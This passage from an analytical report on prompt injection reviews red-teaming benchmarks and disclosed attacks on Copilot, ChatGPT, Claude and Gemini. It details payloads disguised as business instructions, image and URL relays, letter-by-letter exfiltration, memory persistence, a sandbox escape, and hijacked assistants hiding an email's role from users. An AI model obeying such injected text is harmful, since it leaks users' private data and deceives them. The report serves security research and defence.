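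Some attacks worked in many settings with only small changes. One person wrote 63 nearly identical payloads that told the agent it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel, and this group succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. Among the broader strategies, planting false reasoning steps for the model to mistake for its own had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. This was only slightly above the overall average, so the choice of strategy explains little about why one attack worked and another failed.

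Participants in the competition had more information than attackers usually have, because they saw the conversation before writing their payload and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so the average attempt is a poor guide to what an expert can do. Most of the models also ran with their private reasoning switched off. Kimi K2 was somewhat more resistant with reasoning on, and the organisers plan to test this more widely.

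### The benchmark in Anthropic's system cards

Gray Swan has since run more competitions and turned the attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they had worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. Muse Spark did best among models from companies other than Anthropic, with a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts.

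The Claude models ran without their extra safeguards, while the other models ran in their public versions, possibly with safeguards, so the setup doesn't obviously favour Anthropic. The gap is also large enough that small differences in method are unlikely to explain it.

The exact figures vary more between versions of the benchmark. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, uses an enlarged version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.8%, more than twice as high as in July. Fable 5's rate rose to 6.5%, from the 2.8% that The Decoder reported for July. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rates, 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The strongest model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

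Between the two cards, Gray Swan also changed how it ran the Claude models. If a classifier for cybersecurity or biology flagged a request, an older Claude model now answered it, as happens in Anthropic's products. These substitutions didn't raise the rates for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 on this benchmark, so the new attacks and scenarios are the more likely reason for the increases.

Even the enlarged benchmark probably underestimates what a direct attacker could do. Models attacked in the competitions usually score worse because participants tailored the attacks to them, so Anthropic now leaves those models out to make the comparison fairer. The remaining models face only attacks developed on other models. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on weaker models rarely work on stronger ones, so the newest and strongest models benefit most. Gray Swan also gives developers the attacks on their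 own models for research. A developer that trained on them could improve its model's score more than the model's resistance to new kinds of attack.

### What repeated attempts add

The formula for repeated jailbreak attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, can also be applied to injection. For Opus 5 in July, p was 0.2% and n was 15, which gives about 3.0%, while Anthropic reported 2.0%. Rounding could explain much of the difference, since a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a p of 3.1% gives about 38%, nearly twice the reported 20.0%, and rounding can't explain that gap.

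The formula fails because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that about 22% of scenarios were vulnerable, with a 14% chance of success on each attempt, and that the rest were immune. The average success rate for one attempt would be about 3.1%, but 15 attempts would succeed in only about 20% of scenarios, because repeated attempts on the immune ones would always fail. The real distribution is surely more complicated, but this simple one reproduces Sol's figures.

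Anthropic's computer-use test shows the same clustering directly. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If each success had been equally likely to fall in any scenario, Shade would have succeeded in about nine of them. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, a success rate there of around 7.5%. VentureBeat's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives an older example. A single computer-use attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, so at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. The reported success rate over 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so every attempt failed in some scenarios.

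An operator therefore can't learn much from an average. An agent that resembles the one weak scenario faces a risk far above 0.54%, and most other agents face a lower one. In the September benchmark, Fable 5.1's remaining weakness was mainly in computer use, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with ordinary tools.

Attempts also add up across victims. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, it would hijack one assistant on average. The average would be the same if the attempts weren't independent, but if successes clustered, the email would be more likely to hijack either no assistants or several.

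### Probes against a stronger attacker

Anthropic adds two safeguards around its models. Probes scan tool results for injected instructions, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. Auto mode combines them, so an attacker has to get past both.

Anthropic measured the effect of the probes on coding agents with Shade, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios, using earlier models. For the September card, Gray Swan also built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended thinking, in which they reason privately before acting.

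| Test | Model | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, original Shade | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| July, original Shade | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| September, original Shade | Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
| September, original Shade | Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| September, stronger Shade | Opus 5 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
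| September, stronger Shade | Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| September, stronger Shade | Sonnet 5 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

In July, Opus 5 looked nearly immune to attacks on coding agents. Two months later, a better attacker succeeded in nine out of ten attempts against it in the same scenarios. The probes blocked most of these attacks, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in every scenario. Opus 5, one of the most resistant commercial models, thus shows the same pattern that Nasr and colleagues found in academic defences.

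Anthropic considers that the stronger test gives the attacker far more leeway than real conditions would, because the attacker had trained on the exact scenarios in the test. This reasoning is fair for an attacker who knows nothing about the target, but it is less reassuring for a popular coding agent, which an attacker can install and practise on.

Substitute models also affected these results. On the original Shade test, 95% of the valid responses attributed to Fable 5.1 came from Opus 4.8, because the cybersecurity classifier had flagged the requests. With the stronger attacker, all the successful attacks attributed to Fable 5.1 involved a substitute, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. The classifier, meant to prevent misuse by users, had made the agent more vulnerable to injection by third parties. Sonnet 5, which had no substitutions in the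 original test, scored about the same in July and September, so substitutions probably also explain much of Opus 5's rise from 0.56% to 2.68%.

The classifier chose which requests Fable 5.1 answered and may have diverted the most dangerous ones, so the results don't show that the model is immune on its own. Eight attacks did hijack Fable 5.1 itself on the browser test, where substitutions were less common.

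Probes made no difference to Fable 5.1 in computer use, where only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded with or without them. The September card also corrects earlier computer-use results for Claude 5 models, because Gray Swan had left thinking on in runs it labelled as having thinking off. With thinking off, Opus 5's attack success rate was 3.57%, not the 0.39% reported in July.

### Whether browser injection is solved

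The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved browser injection rests on one row of the July system card. Attacks by professional red-teamers were tried ten times in each of 129 browser scenarios. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, across 11 scenarios; with auto mode on, none succeeded. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) highlights benchmark figures from the same card, but its headline makes a more modest claim.

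The result isn't due to Opus 5 alone. Auto mode also reduced successful attacks on Mythos 5 from 29.7% of attempts to zero, and on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. This made Opus 4.8 nearly as safe in this test as a model that rarely gave way to attacks. The improvement came mostly from the safeguards, so it matters how well they would withstand someone trying to defeat them.

The browser test doesn't resolve that. Anthropic says the attacks in the September version, which has 110 scenarios, came from testing Opus 4.7 and were then applied to newer models, so the attackers weren't revising their payloads in response to auto mode. This can matter a lot. In the coding tests, a better attacker raised Opus 5's rate with probes on from 0.39% to 18.21%. Auto mode's second classifier should help, but Anthropic reports no comparable test of the two together.

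Finding no successes in a limited number of attempts also doesn't rule out a low success rate. The July test included 1,290 attempts with auto mode on. If the true rate were 0.23%, a test of that size would still have about a 5% chance of finding no successes. At that rate, a web page that reached a thousand users' assistants would hijack two or three of them. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but the clustering in other tests suggests that they aren't. If the 129 scenarios are counted instead of the attempts, up to about 2.3% of similar situations could be vulnerable without any of them appearing in the test.

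Anthropic also built the scenarios, ran the test and sells the product. It has published unflattering results, including the 90.93% rate and a single success against Fable 5 with auto mode on, which leaves little reason to suspect it of hiding failures. But a company tends to test for attacks it has already thought of. Users who turn auto mode off still have the probes, but the browser results don't cover the probes without auto mode.

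The evidence supports the narrower claim that auto mode stops nearly all the attacks in a good set of existing browser attacks. That is a large practical improvement over the models of early 2026, and it is compatible with OpenAI's view that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

A public contest against finished products would be a better test, because outsiders could adapt their attacks to the safeguards. Anthropic included results from live bug bounties in earlier system cards, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still in preparation in July. Gray Swan has since organised a three-week public bounty for indirect injection against production agents, sponsored by Reflection and other developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, states that Beam is taking part but gives no results.

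## Case reports from Microsoft Copilot

Outside researchers already attack finished products without waiting for a contest. Microsoft Copilot is a useful case to follow over time because researchers have repeatedly broken its security and Microsoft has fixed it after their reports. The name covers several assistants. The consumer version answers general questions and can connect to a user's personal accounts. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, also searches an employee's email, files and chats. Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers published at least six attacks that could extract private data from one version or the other, including three that could send it out through an image.

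### How an image leaks data

A web page contains the addresses of its images rather than the images themselves, and the browser requests each image from the server named in its address. The request includes the rest of the address, such as a file path or a search term, and servers usually log the requests they receive.

A hijacked model can leak a secret by writing an image URL that begins with the address of the attacker's server and ends with the secret. When the browser displays the answer, it requests the image, and the attacker reads the secret in the server's log. The server doesn't have to send back a picture, so the user may see only a broken image.

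Besides filtering outside addresses from the answer, developers can block this leak in the browser. A website can send the browser a content security policy, which lists the servers from which the browser may load images and other content. If the model writes an image address on an unlisted server, the browser doesn't send the request. This works however persuasive the payload was, because the browser doesn't interpret the text.

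But a policy usually lists whole domains, so the browser checks only the server's name in an address. The browser also can't control what a listed server does after receiving a request. If that server will fetch any address it receives, an attacker can use it as a relay.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse the attack step by step in *EchoLeak*, using public information and without reproducing the attack.

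The attack began with an email from outside the organisation. The attacker had no access to the organisation's Copilot and needed only an employee's email address. The message was plain text with no malware attached, so an ordinary mail filter was unlikely to stop it.

The employee didn't have to open the email, but it had no effect until Copilot retrieved it. Copilot looks for material relevant to the user's question, and a short email about one subject would match few questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email with sections on subjects that employees often ask about, such as leave and induction, and repeated the payload in each. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

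Microsoft had a classifier meant to block injected instructions before they reached the model. The email got past it by directing its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI assistant, so it read like ordinary office correspondence, which often contains instructions. The payload told the model to put the most sensitive information in its context window into an address and, citing compliance, not to mention the email. The user therefore could not tell from the answer that the email was its source.

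Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but the filter recognised only the most common of the several ways to write a link in Markdown. Aim Labs used another form to get a working link into the answer, though the user still had to click it. The filter had the same gap for images, which the browser loads without a click.

The content security policy then blocked the image, because the attacker's server wasn't on its list of allowed domains. The list included many Microsoft domains, so Aim Labs searched them for a service that could relay the request. A SharePoint service would fetch an outside address, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service would fetch one without any action from the victim. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the secret to the attacker's server.

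Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral describe later changes that strip images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. They also describe reported options to restrict Copilot's external communications.

Ravia calls the central failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source made the model use trusted data without the user's consent. An outside email has no legitimate reason to refer to secrets elsewhere in the context window. Ravia thinks defenders should look for scope violations, since a general search for malicious text can easily miss an attack written as a polite email.

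Reddy and Gujral also think that separating trusted from untrusted text would help with the injection but wouldn't be enough to stop the zero-click leak. They have more confidence in a strict content security policy or a signed media proxy. The proxy is a server that fetches only images whose addresses carry a valid signature, which a hijacked model couldn't forge. These judgements are theoretical. Reddy and Gujral refer to "our tests" in a note on their comparison, but they say elsewhere in the paper that they ran no experiments.

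The paper is also inconsistent about keeping outside email away from internal data. According to the text, EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, but the comparison lists a similar restriction, using only internal sources by default, as failing to stop the zero-click leak. The text is more convincing, since a payload that never enters the context window can't hijack the model. However, the restriction would make Copilot less useful, because employees often need answers that combine a supplier's email with internal files.

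Reddy and Gujral make too broad a claim when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. In a note on the disclosure, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, and Zenity Labs credits Rehberger with finding the image technique more than two years earlier. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks needed the user to direct the assistant to a malicious source, or could take only limited kinds of data. EchoLeak needed only ordinary use and could take anything in the context window.

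### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

The security company Varonis found three attacks that began with a click on a link to Microsoft's own website. A link could open Copilot with a question already entered, so an attacker could write the question and send the link to someone else. Phishing filters would be checking a genuine Microsoft address, and the model would receive the attacker's words as the user's input. Training a model to distrust documents would not help much, because the payload wasn't in a document.

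The Reprompt attack, published in January 2026, affected the consumer version of Copilot but not Microsoft 365 Copilot. It leaked data through Copilot's ability to open web addresses. According to Varonis, in an account republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, Copilot usually required a valid reason before opening an address and could alter sensitive data before sending it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that the safeguards against leaks covered only the initial request. The payload bypassed them by making Copilot repeat its actions.

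The attacker's server could reply with new instructions based on what Copilot had sent. If an answer revealed the victim's industry, for example, the next instruction could target more valuable information. This exchange continued after the victim closed the chat. Someone who inspected the original link could not tell what data the attack would take, because the later instructions were on the attacker's server. Sending new instructions during an attack counts as command and control in the promptware scheme. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, about five months after Varonis reported it, according to The Next Web.

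SearchLeak, published in June 2026, used a similar link against the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The link made Copilot search the victim's data and put the results into an image address. Taler (2026) lists login codes, email messages and meeting details among the data an attacker could steal. Even a small leak can be serious, because the few digits of a login code may be enough to get into another account.

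Copilot had a safeguard that converted its answers to plain text, which would have stopped the browser from loading an image. But the safeguard acted only on the finished answer, while the browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it. Varonis found that the browser had already sent the image request before the safeguard took effect. This is a race condition, and a fix would have to check text before any of it reaches the browser.

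The content security policy still blocked requests to the attacker's server, so Varonis used Microsoft's Bing search engine as a relay. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports that Microsoft classed the flaw as critical but gave it a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores don't measure how often anyone exploited the flaw.

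CoSnitch, an attack on Copilot published in August 2026, got its name because Copilot helped the researchers carry it out. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes how Copilot explained its reasons whenever it refused a request. Varonis used these explanations to work out Copilot's safeguards, and eventually built a link that ran a prompt as soon as the victim clicked it. The prompt could tell Copilot to send data to the attacker's server.

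The attack could take only what the victim had shared in conversations with Copilot, unless they had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, in which case it could search those too. The main failure was that Copilot ran the prompt in a link when the user opened it, without asking them to confirm that the prompt was theirs.

CoSnitch also included a way to plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory through a web page that the user asked it to summarise. Varonis warned that the instructions would survive changing a password and re-enrolling a device. Those measures remove an intruder who has stolen a login, but the instructions are stored in the user's own saved data. Someone would have to find and delete them, or Microsoft would have to stop outside text from entering memory. Microsoft patched the flaws on its servers under CVE-2026-24301.

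Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft had patched Reprompt, so CoSnitch is not evidence that the patch failed. SearchLeak affected a different version of Copilot, but it suggests that Microsoft hadn't removed the same kind of entry point from every version of Copilot by the time it patched Reprompt.

### ChatMate

Microsoft 365 Copilot can also write and run Python code, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet or make a chart. It runs the code in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an escape from that sandbox found at Rubrik Zero Labs, a security company's research group.

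The attack started when a user gave Copilot a document containing hidden instructions. Copilot's safety layer blocked code that openly inspected its surroundings, but it inferred intent from the visible code, which Lahav disguised as harmless work. The code then gained full control inside the sandbox and escaped to the computer running the sandbox. Knight (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, summarised the result as one Word document breaking out into Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

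The sandbox had no internet connection, but the computer running it did. According to HeadTopics' Japanese report *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, the escape depended on a path traversal flaw in Azure's container software, which let a program reach files outside its permitted area. A developer who applied Willison's three conditions to the sandbox alone would have concluded that it could not communicate with the outside.

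The attacker could then type prompts into the victim's Copilot, read the full answers and decide what to ask next. In Rubrik's demonstration, the attacker asked for documents containing passwords and summaries of personal meetings, while the victim saw only a harmless answer about the uploaded document. Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution" and presents ChatMate as its first public demonstration. Lahav acknowledges that Reprompt had already used a similar loop. However, Reprompt worked through Copilot's normal web access, without a person typing general prompts.

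Rubrik reported the flaw, CVE-2026-32193, in February 2026. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in April and paid a $48,000 bounty. The fix addressed a conventional software flaw and would not by itself prevent another document from hijacking the model. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a similar attack on another Copilot product, in which a malicious add-on took commands from an attacker's server and sent back the user's mail, files and chat history.

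### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the group that had found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, reports three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The group found them by using AI agents to write and test malicious prompts.

All three began like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot read while helping its recipient. Microsoft's injection classifier again failed to stop the email. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) quotes Cato's finding that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one presented as a business requirement. Rahman and Kim measured the same kind of reframing in the laboratory. The refusal gave little protection because an attacker could change the stated reason.

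The attacks differed in how the data got out:

- **An image fetched through Bing (CVE-2026-124115).** Copilot put confidential information into an image address. Bing fetched the address and passed the information to an outside server.
- **A saved document (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot created a file containing an address with confidential information in it. When a Microsoft background service processed the file, it opened the address and sent the information out.
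- **The code sandbox (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot ran Python code that sent the information straight to an outside server, despite restrictions on the sandbox's network access.

The image attack used the same relay as SearchLeak. The version of Copilot's content security policy that Ravia published in 2025 already allowed images from Bing, so this part of the route had been public for more than a year. An allowed domain isn't necessarily a usable relay, and Microsoft has good reasons to let Copilot show images from its own search engine. But after EchoLeak had used a Teams service as a relay, it would have made sense to check every allowed service for the same behaviour.

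In the other two leaks, the requests came from Microsoft's servers rather than the user's browser, so a better policy would not have stopped them. The document attack could leak data after the chat had ended, so closing the window did not protect the user. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that the sandbox leak succeeded even though Microsoft had documented the sandbox as blocking outgoing network traffic.

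The three exits worked independently, so an attacker who found one closed could try another. An attacker could in principle also combine them, though Cato did not demonstrate all three in one attack. Microsoft patched the sandbox exit on 17 September, but customers remained exposed to the other two for nearly two months, until Microsoft patched the document exit on 11 November and the image exit on 15 November.

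### Repair times and known exploitation

The table counts only clicks on a malicious link. The repair times for ReLeak are ranges because Punto Informatico gives the dates of the first and last reports (29 July and 20 August 2026) but does not specify which flaw each date refers to.

| Attack | Clicks | Exit route | Time from report to fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 0 | Image relayed by Teams | About 4 months | None, according to Microsoft |
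| Reprompt | 1 | Copilot's own web requests | About 5 months | None described |
| SearchLeak | 1 | Image relayed by Bing | Not known | None reported |
| CoSnitch | 1 | Request to the attacker's server | 9 months at most | None described |
| ChatMate | 0, but the victim must give Copilot the document | Internet connection of the computer under the sandbox | About 2 months | None described |
| ReLeak, image | 0 | Image relayed by Bing | 12–16 weeks | None known to Cato |
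| ReLeak, document | 0 | Address opened by a background service | 12–15 weeks | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, sandbox | 0 | Direct request from the sandbox | 4–7 weeks | None known to Cato |

Microsoft fixed the two sandbox flaws faster than the other flaws with known dates. This may be because the sandbox flaws broke a clear rule, that code in the sandbox must not reach the internet, and engineers could look for the point where it did. It is harder to decide which images, links and documents an assistant should still produce. But there are too few cases to be confident in this explanation, and the flaws also differed in severity.

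Microsoft made the repairs on its servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. They had little chance to protect themselves before that. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak.

Each demonstration shows that a path from the attacker's text to the attacker's server existed when the researchers tested it, but not how often an attack would succeed. An email sent to a thousand employees would leak data only from those whose questions made Copilot retrieve the email, and only when the classifier missed it and the model followed its instructions. An attacker might need to try several versions before one worked. Researchers can show that a flaw exists with a few successes, but to estimate the risk they would also have to count the failures.

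These reports also do not show that criminals used the attacks. Researchers developed ReLeak and reported the flaws privately, although Fadilpašić's headline attributes it to "hackers" and calls it a "campaign". Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) found no reports of active exploitation of SearchLeak, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak.

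This is reassuring but not conclusive. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen at most a broken image, so the lack of reports from victims is weak evidence that no one was attacked. Microsoft can judge better, because several of these leaks passed through its own relays and would probably have left traces there, but outsiders can't check those records.

### Microsoft's position and Cato's verdict

Another Copilot flaw shows what can happen when a fix targets the wording of an attack. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026), the researcher Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document that made Copilot halve the financial figures in a new report. Copilot also copied the instructions into that report in white text. When Måløy used the report as a source for another draft, without the original document, the same thing happened.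 The attack can spread false figures through files that colleagues have good reason to trust, though it isn't zero-click and sends no data out.

Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026. It first blocked the original wording and later moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy then got the full attack to work on GPT-5.6 with modified instructions, and could still reproduce this type of attack on 28 July, 144 days after reporting it.

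According to The Hacker News, Microsoft says its injection classifiers help stop dangerous prompts but may not be active everywhere people use Copilot. Microsoft also offers tools to inspect incoming email and safeguards that run while Copilot answers. Using several layers is reasonable, and EchoLeak had to get past several controls. But the classifier failed against both EchoLeak and ReLeak, so later controls had to stop the data from leaving, and they also had gaps.

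Infosecurity Magazine quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The number of published attacks is a poor measure of progress because it depends on how many researchers are looking and how good their tools are. Cato's AI agents could try many more prompts than a person, and Copilot had gained new features since EchoLeak, including some that created new ways for data to leak.

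Still, the criticism is fair on the main point. Eighteen months after EchoLeak became public, the same team could again start with an email, get past the same kind of classifier and send data out through a Microsoft service that the content security policy trusted. Microsoft had closed the specific routes researchers reported but had not fixed the general weakness that let a stranger use an email to direct a search of an employee's files.

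## Case reports from other assistants

Researchers have also extracted private data from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and several smaller products. The payloads resemble those that worked on Copilot, but the data leaked through more routes. In most cases, a developer had assumed that some kind of output, such as an unaltered web address or a calendar entry, could not leak private data.

### Web pages opened from the vendor's servers

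ChatGPT's Deep Research agent spends five to thirty minutes reading websites and files, then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other accounts. In June 2025 the security company Radware found that a single email could make the agent send out personal details from the inbox. Radware called the attack ShadowLeak.

In Radware's *ShadowLeak* demonstration, the inbox contained a message with an employee's full name and home address. The attacker's message looked like a routine email about a restructuring. Its instructions, which could be invisible to a human reader, told the agent to open a supposed staff lookup page and include the employee's details in the URL. When the user asked for research on that day's emails, the agent read both messages and opened the page, which was on the attacker's server.

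Radware also describes its failed attempts, which disclosures often leave out. The agent refused a direct request to send the details to an outside address, as well as several disguised versions. Later versions got it to use its browsing tool, but the web request often failed or arrived without the details. The agent displayed part of its reasoning, which helped the researchers work out which step had gone wrong. They succeeded by having the agent encode the details before sending them, supposedly for security. According to Radware, this worked because the model did the encoding itself, so the software that carried out the web request received only a meaningless string.

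OpenAI already limited which images ChatGPT could display, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open. The request also came from OpenAI's servers, so neither a content security policy in the user's browser nor the employer's network filters could block it.

Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests. OpenAI later published part of an email with the same text, without naming ShadowLeak, and said the email had worked 50% of the time in testing. Neither company says how many attempts it made. Radware had several variants of the email, so the two may have tested different ones. Even the lower rate would be enough for an attacker, who can easily send a second email.

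OpenAI fixed the flaw behind ShadowLeak in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it. The fix restricted ChatGPT to opening URLs exactly as it received them. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that this blocked the attack because the agent could no longer add a user's data to a URL.

### One address per character

ZombieAgent, an attack that Radware reported the following month, got around the new rule, which was based on the assumption that an unaltered URL could not carry a secret. The attacker's email supplied a fixed list of URLs, one for each letter and digit and one for a space, and the agent opened them in the order that spelled out the secret. The agent never altered a URL, but the attacker could read the secret in the server's log.

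The capacity of this channel is easy to calculate. If every URL is equally likely, a choice among N of them carries log₂ N bits. With 26 letters, ten digits and a space:

log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits per request

Sending a six-digit login code takes six requests, one for each digit. The code contains only about 19.9 bits, so a more efficient mapping could reduce this to four. A long email would take thousands of requests, but passwords, login codes and names are short.

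With a simple list of URLs, requests may arrive out of order, and software that stores recent pages may not request the same URL twice. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a version with a separate set of URLs for each position in the message. For a six-digit code, the attacker would need 60 URLs instead of ten.

The attack could reach data in Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, as well as the user's chat history and saved memories. The email version was zero-click, since the user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with their mail. In another version, the user had to give ChatGPT a file containing the payload.

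Radware also made the leak persistent. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking memory in any chat that used a connected account, and by stopping ChatGPT from opening an attacker's URLs from memory. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connected account afterwards. A malicious file could add an instruction to memory to read an email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message. The email held the URLs, so the memory didn't need to contain any. A second saved instruction told ChatGPT to remember sensitive information that the user shared.

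Another variant collected email addresses from the inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which automatically mailed the payload to each address. This is lateral movement in the promptware scheme, although the attacker's server copied the payload. Radware also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, an attack that did not require sending any data out.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates the public report to 8 January 2026.

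### OpenAI's index of public addresses

Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a stricter test. An agent may open a URL automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler has already recorded that exact URL on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so a URL it has recorded is unlikely to contain one user's private data. For any other URL, the agent must try a different site or the system warns the user.

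OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found it inadequate. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker could use one as a relay. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

The remaining warnings also depend on users paying attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show how often users would approve an attack.

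The index stops an attacker from using URLs created for one victim, but it does not fully prevent leaks. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger notes that he described the one-URL-per-letter method in 2023 and that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges it still works. A large website or blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough for an attacker to assign one to each letter and digit. With 1,000 pages, each request could carry three digits, so a six-digit code would take two requests.

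Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from opening the same URL twice in a session, or storing the response for a few minutes. About 85% of six-digit codes contain a repeated digit, so an attacker with one page per digit would usually lose part of the code. The attacker could avoid this by using a separate set of pages for each position, but all of them would have to be in the index.

Rehberger still calls OpenAI's change a significant improvement, and that seems right. The attacker now needs pages that the crawler has already found and can send only a little data with each request. He also worries that some OpenAI development teams may not apply the check. An earlier protection was missing from ChatGPT's apps for macOS and iOS.

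### The same leak in Claude

Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude's web-fetching tool, which was supposed to open only URLs that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned (Willison, 2026). In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that the tool would also follow links on pages it had already fetched.

Paul built a website where he told Claude that it had to identify its user before it could continue. Claude then spelled out the answer by following nested links, one letter at a time. The site generated the links as Claude went. The attack obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude knew from memories of earlier conversations. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the page would not have seen them.

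Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the flaw, and it paid him no bounty. It then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. The gap had been public for ten months, since Willison quoted Anthropic's developer documentation in September 2025. The documentation listed URLs from earlier fetches among those the tool could open and warned of a residual risk. The fix closes this route but makes the tool less useful, because Claude can no longer use it to follow links from page to page.

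### Entries in a shared calendar

An assistant can also leak data without opening a URL, if it writes the data somewhere the attacker can read. The security company Miggo demonstrated this with Google's Gemini assistant, in an attack made public in January 2026. Gemini could read all of a user's calendar, including private meetings.

The attacker sent the user a calendar invitation with a payload in the event's description. According to CyberInsider, the payload had no effect until the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini then read the day's events, including the attacker's. As the payload instructed, it created a new event and put a summary of the user's meetings in the description. Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026) notes that in many companies' configurations, the event's participants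 could read that description.

SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the theft as a bypass of Google Calendar's privacy controls. Those controls kept the attacker out of private meetings, but Gemini could open them on the user's behalf, which made it a confused deputy.

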